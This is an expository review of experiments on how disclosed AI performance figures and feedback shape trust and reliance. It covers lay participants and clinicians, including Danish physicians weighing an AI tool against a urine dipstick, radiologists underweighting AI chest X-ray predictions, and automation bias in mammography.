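Overstating the 60% accurate AI's accuracy as 90% raised agreement by 3.9 percentage points, and understating the better AI's accuracy lowered it by 3.0. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, participants varied too much for either difference to be statistically significant on its own. The overstatement did not visibly reduce participants' own accuracy. Those with the 60% accurate AI got 60.8% of faces right when they believed it was 90% accurate, and 59.6% when they knew its true accuracy.

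Unlike in the hotel-review study, a low figure did not raise agreement above the level with no figure. This may be partly because Boyd and colleagues told participants that the AI "generates a correct decision 60% of the time", which is closer in wording to "5 out of 10 times" than to "an accuracy of 60%".

Boyd and colleagues also conclude that people can sense how accurate an AI really is, because participants agreed more with the more accurate AI regardless of the accuracy figure they had read. Some of that difference would arise even if participants ignored the AI. On their own they were right about 56.5% of the time, and anyone who is right more often than not will agree more with an AI that is right more often. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, replacing the 60% accurate AI with the 90% accurate one would raise agreement by about 4 points, compared with the observed rise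 of 6 to 7 points.

### Traffic lights and warnings

Users who see an accuracy percentage have to judge for themselves whether it is good. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) instead tested labels that show a trustworthiness rating. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, most with a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness. Trust and willingness to use the product rose from red to green. Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light, so a manufacturer would do better to omit a red label.

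In this study, a bad rating lowered trust compared with no rating, whereas in Lai and Tan's, even a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing, raised it. This may be because everybody understands a red light as a warning. It may also be because Pfeuffer's participants saw all three colours and could compare them, while each of Lai and Tan's workers saw only one figure. A clinician who reads a single AUC on a screen also has nothing to compare it with.

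Warnings about a model's weaknesses had less effect in a medical task. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 UK adults to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before the task, four groups saw either no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's prediction.

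Whether the examples were confident or unconfident did not affect trust. The warning about altered photographs changed people's ratings of individual cases compared with the group that saw no examples. But it did not change their trust in the system as a whole once the researchers accounted for characteristics such as how readily each person trusts AI. Ratings did not get closer to the AI's actual performance over the 15 cases.

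Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. Their strongest evidence is the gap between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on that person's set of cases. But the AI did better on some sets than on others, so this gap would vary between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, only slightly more than the further 5.4% explained by the introduction. The study also can't show how stating an accuracy figure affects trust, because every participant received one.

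### Choosing a tool and following its advice

Patients give stated performance a lot of weight when they choose between AI tools. Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. The labels varied in eight respects, including how often the app was right for people with and without the condition. Stating high rather than low performance raised the chance that a patient would trust the app by 16.6 percentage points, and the chance that they would be willing to use it by 14.9 points.

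The patients cared much less about where the figures came from. Testing on outside data rather than the developer's own raised trust by only 2.8 points, even though a developer's figures may not hold elsewhere, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model. In a second experiment, in which patients rated one label at a time, they were also more likely to believe a label that reported high performance, although a good result is no evidence that the label is correct.

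A larger survey also found that people prefer AI that performs well. Wighton reports in *Medical AI* (2026) that 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of imaginary medical visits in which an AI helped to diagnose a rash. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, describing the AI as at least as good as a specialist raised the chance that people would choose a visit by up to 32.5%, compared with 18.4% for having a clinician present. An accuracy percentage alone would not give people this comparison with a specialist.

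Both surveys measured stated preference, and neither gave participants any advice to follow. Preferring the device with better figures is sensible, so even a strong preference is not a sign of over-reliance. A patient might choose the more accurate app and then ignore its alerts, or go to hospital after every false alarm.

Asking people how much they trust a tool can also miss changes in what they do. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, showed online workers a model's estimate of the chance of rain, or of a borrower repaying a loan. The workers then said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Some saw the model's raw probabilities, some saw calibrated ones, and some saw calibrated ones that the researchers had adjusted for the way people perceive probabilities. The adjustment came from prospect theory, a theory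 of decision-making by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which describes the weight w that people give to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value the researchers used for US participants, people treat a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 5% as if it were about 11%. The researchers made the displayed probabilities more extreme to cancel this out. Workers' decisions then followed the model's predictions more closely, but their reported trust was about the same for every version. The adjustment would not suit a doctor who wants to combine a model's probability with other evidence, because she needs the unadjusted one.

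### What could carry over to clinicians

These effects are unlikely to be the same size among clinicians. On their own, Lai and Tan's workers were guessing and Boyd and colleagues' participants did little better, so they risked very little by following the AI. A radiologist who is usually right has more to lose by deferring to it, and she can weigh the stated figure against her own reading of the scan. Yin and colleagues found that a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference, but they caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might.

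The same accuracy percentage can mean something different in a hospital, where the condition being predicted may be rare. Half of the hotel reviews were fake, so guessing would score 50% and 87% was clearly good. In the University of Michigan study of the Epic Sepsis Model, 6.6% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never raised an alert would have been right 93% of the time. A clinician who judged that 93% as if it came from the hotel-review task would badly overrate the model.

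Clinicians may well also struggle to tell whether an accuracy figure is good. The numeracy research that Lai and Tan cite includes doctors, and Hospital Pharmacy Europe misread Epic's AUCs. Frequency wording doesn't help much with an AUC, because "ranks 91 of 100 pairs correctly" doesn't describe anything a clinician does. It works better for predictive value, where "12 of every 100 alerts are right" describes what a clinician can expect from the first Epic model at Michigan. Lai and Tan's result suggests that such wording could make clinicians more cautious about a weak tool, but their study didn't test it on clinicians or predictive values.

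Being good with numbers might make clinicians respond more strongly to a stated figure. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, high performance raised willingness to use the device by 19.4 points among more numerate patients and 9.8 among less numerate ones. Pfeuffer found that people who knew more about AI tended to trust green-labelled products more and red-labelled products less. If clinicians resemble these groups, a figure of 50% should impress them less than it impressed Lai and Tan's workers, and a figure of 95% may impress them more. Responding more strongly would help clinicians if the figure held at their own hospital, but would mislead them otherwise.

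A stated accuracy figure is likely to matter most to clinicians when a tool is new. It mattered most to the workers in Yin and colleagues' study before they saw the model's score, which they got after 20 cases. A doctor may wait weeks to find out whether an alert was right, or never find out, so the stated figure could influence her for much longer.

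## How clinicians weigh an AI whose error rates they have been told

Doctors use tests with known error rates every day, so they might treat an AI tool with a stated sensitivity and specificity like any other test. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) examined whether they do in *AI adoption by human experts*. They showed Danish primary care physicians the result of either an AI tool or a familiar urine test, and told both groups the same error rates.

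### An AI tool and a dipstick with the same figures

A woman who feels burning when she urinates may have a bacterial infection, which antibiotics treat, or a condition they won't help. A laboratory culture gives a firm answer but takes two to four days. Until then, doctors rely on her symptoms, her history and a dipstick, a test strip that reacts to white blood cells in the urine.

The experiment ran online in late 2025 with 372 physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's primary care clinics. The invitation didn't mention AI, so enthusiasts and sceptics had no special reason to sign up. Each physician read six invented cases. For each one, they estimated the probability of an infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative result, chosen at random, and answered both questions again.

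The researchers gave 193 physicians a result from a dipstick and the other 179 a result from a hypothetical AI tool that predicts the culture result from the patient's medical records and her dipstick. They asked the second group to assume the tool was clinically approved. Both groups read that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, which is close to how the dipstick performs in Danish practice.

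Physicians with the dipstick changed their probability estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. Those with the AI tool changed theirs by 7.6 points (41%) less.

A low opinion of the stated figures doesn't explain the gap. Before the experiment gave them any numbers, the physicians estimated the dipstick's sensitivity at about 76% and its specificity at about 50%, so a tool with 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity should have looked slightly better than the test they already used. Even among physicians who had underestimated both the dipstick's sensitivity and its specificity, the AI result moved opinion 5.5 points less.

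Huang and colleagues argue that a physician who follows Bayes' rule should respond identically to the two results. That isn't quite right, because the AI tool used the patient's medical history, some of which the physicians had read before they saw the result. Evidence that overlaps with what a doctor already knows should change the doctor's judgment less. But the overlap was small, because the cases gave little more than the woman's age, her symptoms and whether she had diabetes, and the tool's listed inputs did not include her current symptoms. The overlap could justify a slightly smaller response to the AI, but probably not one 41% smaller.

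### What a positive and a negative result are worth

The stated figures determine how much each result should change a physician's estimate that a patient is infected. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 for a positive result and 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3 for a negative one. If she starts at 50%, or odds of 1, a positive result should raise her estimate to 67% (odds of 2) and a negative one should lower it to 25% (odds of 1/3). The negative result should change her estimate more, by 25 percentage points compared with 17. The test misses a fifth of infected women but wrongly flags two fifths of uninfected ones, so it is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one.

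The comparison has to use odds, because percentage points depend on the starting estimate. A physician who starts below 25% should move further in percentage points after a positive result, even though the negative result is still the stronger evidence. Huang and colleagues therefore fitted an extended version of Bayes' rule to the physicians' answers:

post-test odds = (pre-test odds)^δ × (likelihood ratio)^β

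Someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly has δ = 1 and β = 1. A β below 1 means she gives the result too little weight, and a β of 0 means she ignores it. For the dipstick, β was 1.07 after positive results and 1.12 after negative ones. For the AI tool, it was 0.87 after positive results, which was not significantly different from 1, and 0.55 after negative ones, which clearly was.

The table converts these weights into probabilities for a physician who starts at 50%.

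| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 67% | 25% |
| Dipstick group | 68% | 23% |
| AI group | 65% | 35% |
| AI group, without those who mostly ignored the tool | 71% | 30% |

Physicians in the dipstick group multiplied the odds by 2.1 after a positive result and divided them by 3.4 after a negative one, so they gave more weight to the negative result, which was the stronger evidence. Physicians in the AI group had read the same two percentages, but they changed the odds by a factor of 1.8 in each direction, as if both results were equally informative.

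Huang and colleagues think the difference comes from training. Medical students learn that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules a disease out, and Danish doctors learn this about the dipstick in particular. They have no such rule for a new AI tool and would have to work out what its result means from the figures. If so, the dipstick group may have done well without using the stated figures. But their earlier beliefs imply weaker likelihood ratios, roughly 1.5 and 1/2, and they revised their estimates by more than that, so the figures may have had some influence on them too.

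Another possible explanation is caution. A doctor who worries about missing an infection might understand that a negative result is strong evidence and still refuse to rely on it when it comes from an unfamiliar tool. Huang and colleagues reply that such a doctor would respond less to negative results than to positive ones, whereas these physicians responded equally to both. The two responses were strikingly close, but the experiment can't exclude the possibility that caution of just the right strength made them so.

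### The third who ignored the tool

The physicians were split in a way the average doesn't show. Huang and colleagues counted a physician as ignoring the results if their estimate changed by less than three percentage points in at least four of the six cases. By this measure, 34.1% of the AI group ignored the results, compared with 6.7% of the dipstick group. Physicians who did not ignore the AI gave a positive AI result at least as much weight as a positive dipstick, but they still gave negative AI results too little weight.

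Physicians who used the tool tended to work in clinics that did more microscopy and held fewer consultations by phone, which the researchers regard as outdated technology in Denmark. Use of the tool was not clearly related to age, sex, familiarity with generative AI or the quality of the clinic's antibiotic prescribing.

The physicians also explained their decisions in their own words. Those who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it used more data than they had, were more likely to use it, while those who mentioned distrust or a lack of transparency were less likely to. One wrote "I don't trust AI yet". This suggests that the stated figures persuaded some physicians but not others. However, the physicians wrote their explanations after judging the cases, so someone who had already decided to follow the tool could have cited its accuracy as a justification.

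An accuracy figure alone is unlikely to persuade a doctor who doubts that she can learn anything about her patient from a computer program. Huang and colleagues suggest explaining what data the tool uses and how it works, though they did not test whether that helps.

### More antibiotics after a reassuring result

Underweighting negative AI results also affected treatment. Physicians prescribed antibiotics in 14% of cases after a negative dipstick and in about 18% after a negative AI result, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). The evidence is stronger for cases in which physicians had planned to prescribe before seeing the result. They dropped the prescription in 40% of these cases after a negative dipstick and in about 25% after a negative AI result, based on 210 decisions. After positive results, prescribing did not differ significantly between the groups.

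The researchers did not decide which of the invented patients had an infection, so they can't say which prescriptions were mistakes. But if the stated error rates are true, the AI's negative results justified cancelling as many prescriptions as the dipstick's did. Unnecessary antibiotics also harm people other than the patient by helping bacteria become resistant.

Huang and colleagues propose adapting the tool to its users by choosing a threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are equal. If both were 70%, for example, a positive result would multiply the odds by 2.3 and a negative one would divide them by 2.3, so doctors who give the two results equal weight would be right. But the tool would then miss 30% of infections instead of 20%. Stating the likelihood ratios next to the result might have the same benefit without the extra missed infections, since doctors would no longer have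 to derive the ratios, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

### Counting the dipstick twice

The second stage of the experiment tested for correlation neglect. Every physician judged three more cases, all with mild symptoms, and this time saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. The two always agreed. The researchers told 195 physicians that the AI tool had not used the dipstick. They told the other 177 that it had, and repeated this on the screen for every case.

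In one version, the AI tool's sensitivity and specificity were 80% and 60%, as before, and the dipstick's were 70% and 50%. The dipstick's likelihood ratios are therefore 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 for a positive result and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for a negative one. These ratios multiply with the AI's if the two tests are independent, but only the AI's ratios apply if the AI's output already fully reflects the dipstick result.

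| | Two positive results | Two negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests: combined ratio | 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 | 1/3 × 0.6 = 1/5 |
| Probability, starting from 50% | 74% | 17% |
| AI has used the dipstick: combined ratio | 2 | 1/3 |
| Probability, starting from 50% | 67% | 25% |

Physicians who knew that the AI had used the dipstick should have changed their estimates less than the other group, but both groups changed them by about 21 points. The difference between the groups was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval from 3.0 points less to 2.8 points more). If the physicians had applied Bayes' rule to their own starting estimates, the difference would have been 7.3 points.

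A physician might reasonably suspect that the tool had missed some of the information in the dipstick, but that would justify giving the dipstick only a little extra weight, not as much as a fully independent test deserves. She might also believe that she reads a dipstick better than the AI does, but fewer than 30% of the physicians said so. Excluding them did not change the finding, nor did excluding those who had ignored the AI in the first stage.

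Double counting also changed prescriptions. Huang and colleagues found that, for the same mild symptoms, the same physicians prescribed 8% of the time after a positive AI result alone and about 16% of the time when the redundant dipstick accompanied it. This comparison includes only 130 decisions, and the cases with both results always came later in the survey, so the order could have contributed to the increase.

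Sensitivity and specificity describe a tool on its own, not how much its result adds to what the doctor already knows. In this study, a plain reminder of the overlap made no measurable difference. Hiding the dipstick result would prevent the double counting, but more than three quarters of the physicians considered it important to see that result separately.

### Radiologists who had seen the AUC

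Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had found similar errors with a real AI model and real patients in an earlier version of their study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. They gave their own probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

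The radiologists knew a good deal about the model's quality. They read in the instructions that Stanford researchers had developed it, that it used only the X-ray, and that it had performed "at or near expert levels" in earlier research. They were also shown a chart of its accuracy and AUC for each condition, with text that correctly explained what an AUC measures, and 50 randomly chosen X-rays with the model's predictions. They had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

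Their confidence was justified, since the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists in the study. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction would have reached 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

The radiologists fell far short of that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. These results held under several other definitions of the correct diagnosis, including one that used only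 the clear-cut cases.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same kind of equation as the Danish researchers and found that radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own. They call this "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias. The 0.26 isn't directly comparable with the Danish weights, because the Danish researchers fixed the value of each result in advance and told the physicians, while Agarwal and colleagues had to estimate the value of each prediction.

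In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Treating the two as independent can move a radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction, which may explain why the AI sometimes did harm. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain it, because a radiologist who moves only a quarter as far as she should still moves in the right direction.

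Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts her patient's chance at 50%. The AI examines the same shadow and gives 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If she treats it as separate evidence, even with a weight of only 0.26, she raises her estimate to 59%. But the AI gave the same shadow a lower probability than she did, which is more likely a reason to lower her estimate. The real radiologists made this kind of error when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%. They raised their own estimates on average, while a correct combination of the two readings would have lowered them.

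An AUC can't prevent this, because it doesn't show what a prediction of 30% adds to a reading of the same X-ray. The Danish physicians at least had figures they could use to calculate the value of each result.

Clinicians also need to know their own accuracy so they can compare it with the AI's. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Agarwal and colleagues cite further work by Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, unless training can correct the errors.

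### A briefing on normal X-rays

In a Singapore clinic, some doctors seem to have weighed positive and negative AI results differently, as the Danish physicians should have. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 primary care doctors there. The clinic had introduced an AI tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Doctors could act on a "normal" result straight away, but a radiologist still checked every X-ray, usually by the next day.

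The clinic had lowered the tool's threshold to miss fewer abnormal X-rays, which gave it a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. A "normal" result therefore divides the odds of an abnormality by more than 10, while an "abnormal" one multiplies them by only 3.3. One doctor recalled from a briefing that the sensitivity was quite high, and said this gave her "mental reassurance" that an X-ray reported as normal most likely was normal. Another wanted to know the sensitivity, the specificity and the standard of comparison before she would trust the tool, as she would for any other investigation. Some doctors found that the tool flagged too much and preferred to wait for the radiologist before acting on an "abnormal" result.

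Both reactions are consistent with the figures. The doctor who felt reassured was using the rule that Danish physicians applied to the dipstick but not to the AI. The Singapore tool had a much higher sensitivity, and the clinic had introduced it to clear normal X-rays, which may have made the rule easier to apply. But the study relied on doctors' accounts of their own trust and did not measure their decisions. The doctors had also used the tool before the interviews, so their experience with it may have affected their trust as much as the briefing did.

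A doctor who remembers only the tool's sensitivity also can't tell how often its "normal" results are wrong. The tool's negative predictive value was 91.3% in the clinic's validation study, so about one "normal" result in 11 was wrong. Together with its sensitivity and specificity, this implies that about half the X-rays in that study were abnormal. During ten weeks of the pilot, the tool flagged 70% of 587 X-rays. If its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about 64% of those X-rays would have been abnormal, and one "normal" result in seven would have been wrong. If fewer were abnormal, "normal" results may well have been more reliable, but the tool must have raised more false alarms than its stated specificity implies.

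### What disclosure itself adds

Every physician in the Danish experiment received the error rates, and every radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' study received the performance chart. Both experiments therefore show how clinicians use such figures, but not the effect of providing them. Without the figures, the Danish physicians might have ignored the AI even more often, or they might have overestimated it and followed it more.

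In the second stage of the Danish experiment, physicians seemed to respond to the size of the accuracy figures they were given. Some read that the AI tool had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, others that it had 80% and 60%. The higher figures should make the gap between a physician's response to positive and to negative results about 50% larger. Among physicians who knew that the AI had used the dipstick, the gap was 49 points with the higher figures and 36 with the lower ones, an increase of 38%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups differed in other ways. The physicians given the higher figures for the AI had used the dipstick in the first stage, while the others had used the AI tool. The group with the higher AI figures was also given a higher accuracy for the dipstick than the other group was.

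No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to see or not see a performance figure on its own. The trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT output with planted errors comes close, but it presented the benchmark accuracy only together with a rating for each case.

Hussain and Lam (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, studied disclosure more directly, though without a comparison group that never saw it. They asked 32 physicians to choose treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, using results from a clinical trial and predictions from a machine-learning model. When the two disagreed, most physicians switched to the treatment the model's predictions supported. They often did so before reading anything about how the model had been trained or validated, so the disclosure came too late to affect those decisions. After reading that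 information, they rated the model as more reliable, yet most could not describe how it had been validated.

Clinicians who aren't given this information make their own assumptions, so they aren't a neutral comparison group either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which physicians were not told whether the AI had been validated. The paper suggests that they probably assumed it was validated and free of errors, and that this may have made them more willing to follow it.

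Comparing separate studies can't show how disclosure affects reliance, because clinicians' willingness to take advice varies so much between them. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted correct AI advice in only 10% of the cases where they had first been wrong. When they had first been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases. For the physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested with CORA, both figures were about 64%. The studies also used different tasks, tools and advice formats, so any effect of disclosure can't be separated from the effects of those differences.

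A trial with clinicians could follow the design of an experiment with lay people. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) varied the quality of an AI lie detector and whether participants knew its accuracy, and found that they gained significantly from its advice only when they knew how accurate it was. The clinician trial would also need to include a poor model, since simply obeying a good one improves results.

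## How experience and feedback compete with the stated figure

After months of using a tool, a clinician can weigh its results on her own patients against the accuracy figure she first read. Lay workers in Yin and colleagues' study did this to some extent once they had seen the model's score. But in a hospital, often nobody records how often the tool is right, so the clinician has to rely on the cases she remembers.

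An AUC is especially hard to revise from experience. It measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients, but a clinician sees one patient at a time and only sometimes learns whether the result was right. At best, she can estimate how often the model is wrong.

### How little ten correct results show

If the tool makes errors independently at a rate e, the chance that its first ten results are all correct is (1 − e)^10.

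| True error rate | Chance that the first ten results are all correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 3% |

A tool that is wrong one time in five will still start with ten correct results about one time in nine. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clinician who sees ten correct results in a row can rule out only error rates above 26%. She would need 59 in a row to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%.

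The stated figure usually rests on far more cases than a clinician's own experience, and a simple way to combine the two is to add up the cases and errors. If the developer tested the tool on 1,000 patients and found 100 errors, ten correct results among her own patients lower the estimated error rate only from 10% to 9.9% (100 / 1,010). That assumes her patients resemble the developer's. If she doubts this, as users of the first Epic Sepsis Model had reason to, she might give the developer's study the weight of only 20 local patients with two errors. Ten correct results would then lower her estimate to 6.7% (2 / 30), while three errors in ten would raise it to 16.7% (5 / 30).

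When the disease is rare, ten correct results show even less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. At those rates, a group of ten women will include no cancers about 92% of the time, so ten correct "normal" results give almost no evidence of how many cancers the AI misses. A radiologist would have to read the mammograms of about 1,250 women to see ten with cancer.

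### Ten correct suggestions, then 12 wrong ones

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of what an AI's early success can do. In the experiment, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI system and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides the patient's next steps.

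| Experience | Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but it made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that put a mammogram in too high a category. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones.

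Radiologists who inferred a lower error rate from the first ten suggestions were reasoning sensibly, because a real tool with a 30% error rate would get all ten right only about 3% of the time. The experiment then changed the tool's performance without warning, as could happen in a hospital if a supplier updates a model or the radiology department buys a new scanner.

The experiment can't show how much the early success mattered, because all 27 radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first. A second group that saw some errors at the start might have followed the wrong suggestions just as often. The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison.

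In a more recent experiment at the University of Nottingham, ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 mammograms that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

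The readers didn't simply defer to the AI. They could look at a suspicious mark and dismiss it, but nothing drew their attention to a cancer the AI had left unmarked. Eye tracking showed that they fixated on those cases slightly less often than they had without AI.

### Late answers and misleading agreement

A false alarm often becomes obvious when someone checks it, while a missed case may be discovered months later in another department, or never. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, only 18.5% agreed that the tool's false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. 43.1% agreed that it rarely missed important bleeds, but they had less opportunity to check for misses.

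Clinicians who don't learn the right answer often compare the tool's output with their own reading instead. One of the Singapore doctors Kuang and colleagues interviewed found the chest X-ray tool "largely credible" because its results matched what the doctors expected. In the survey of remote radiologists, 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

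Agreement is some evidence of accuracy. If a doctor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree in 68% of cases and be right in 94% of those. But when a radiologist and an AI look at the same scan, their errors can be related, because a misleading scan can lead both to the wrong answer.

Trust can therefore rise or fall without showing whether the clinician has learned anything. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports two surveys of a radiology department, taken six months apart, about an algorithm that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The share of respondents who said the algorithm made them feel more secure in their reporting rose from 46% to 78%, while the share who wanted to keep using it fell from 62% to 56%. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey,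 Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which student and qualified radiographers came to trust an AI less as they worked with it, even though correct feedback from the AI generally improved their accuracy.

Trust in one recommendation may also affect trust in the next. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants who trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the following one more, although this is only an association. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

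Even years of observation may not show why clinicians come to agree with an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists for five years as they worked with an AI that detects clots in the lungs, and found that their diagnoses and the AI's converged. The radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Pressure to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits could also explain the convergence.

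Experience can still teach clinicians which cases a tool gets wrong, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they learned a chest X-ray tool's typical errors through use and rechecked those findings more carefully. If they are right, a doctor could rely on a tool appropriately without a good estimate of its overall accuracy. The interviews didn't test whether the radiologists had identified the errors correctly.

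### Prostate scans before and after feedback

Feedback on past cases could replace this guesswork with a measured record. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this with eight practising radiologists who read magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans for clinically significant prostate cancer. Biopsy results provided the correct answer for every test scan.

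In the first study, each radiologist read 75 scans. For each scan, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's yes-or-no prediction and any suspicious areas it had outlined, and could then change their answer. At least 30 days later, they began a second study of 100 scans, half of them repeats. It opened with a page showing how accurate the radiologist had been alone and with the AI's help, and how accurate the AI had been. They had to answer a question about one of these figures before continuing.

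| | AUC | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: radiologists alone | 0.674 | 63.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| First study: radiologists with AI | 0.701 | 66.2% | 80.4% | 59.9% |
| First study: AI alone | 0.730 | 69.3% | 82.6% | 63.5% |
| Second study: radiologists with AI | 0.732 | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| Second study: AI alone | 0.790 | 76.0% | 87.5% | 70.6% |

Each AUC in the table is the average of sensitivity and specificity, because the radiologists and the AI gave yes-or-no answers. The researchers also report AUCs for the same model of 0.91 on its training scans and 0.80 on 200 test scans, presumably calculated from its underlying scores. A radiologist who had read "AUC 0.91" might well have been surprised when the tool was wrong on three scans in ten.

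In the first study, the radiologists gained from the AI but would have done better by copying it. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 181 of 600 readings, and they switched in only 37 of these. The two measures of appropriate reliance, calculated from the published counts, show that they rejected most of the AI's good advice as well as most of its bad advice. When the radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, the radiologist switched in 29 of 109 readings, a relative AI reliance of 27%. When the radiologist was right and the AI was wrong, the radiologist kept the correct answer in 64 of 72, a relative self-reliance of 89%.

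The same counts show why agreement is a poor test of accuracy. The radiologists' first diagnosis matched the AI's in 419 readings, and both were wrong in 112 of them. If the radiologists had treated every disagreement as an AI error, they would have estimated its error rate almost correctly, counting 181 errors when it made 184. But the AI was wrong in only 72 of those 181 readings, and the radiologists would have missed the 112 errors they shared with it.

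After the feedback, the radiologists were no more accurate. On the 50 scans used in both studies, their accuracy with AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, compared with 70.0% for the AI alone. None of the measures changed significantly. The radiologists were slightly more confident in the second study than when they had read the same scans on their own.

The radiologists agreed with the AI a little more often in the second study, in 78.4% of readings compared with 75.5% at the end of each case in the first study. But the two figures cover different scans. The AI was right on 70% of the repeated scans and 82% of the new ones, and radiologists who are usually right will agree more often with an AI that makes fewer mistakes. When they disagreed with the AI in the second study, they were right in only 61 of 173 readings.

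In the second study, Chen and colleagues also switched to showing the radiologists the AI's prediction before they made their own diagnosis, which can itself make people follow advice more. No group did the second study without feedback, so the effect of feedback can't be separated from the effect of the new order. Feedback may have had no effect, or the two changes may have partly cancelled each other out.

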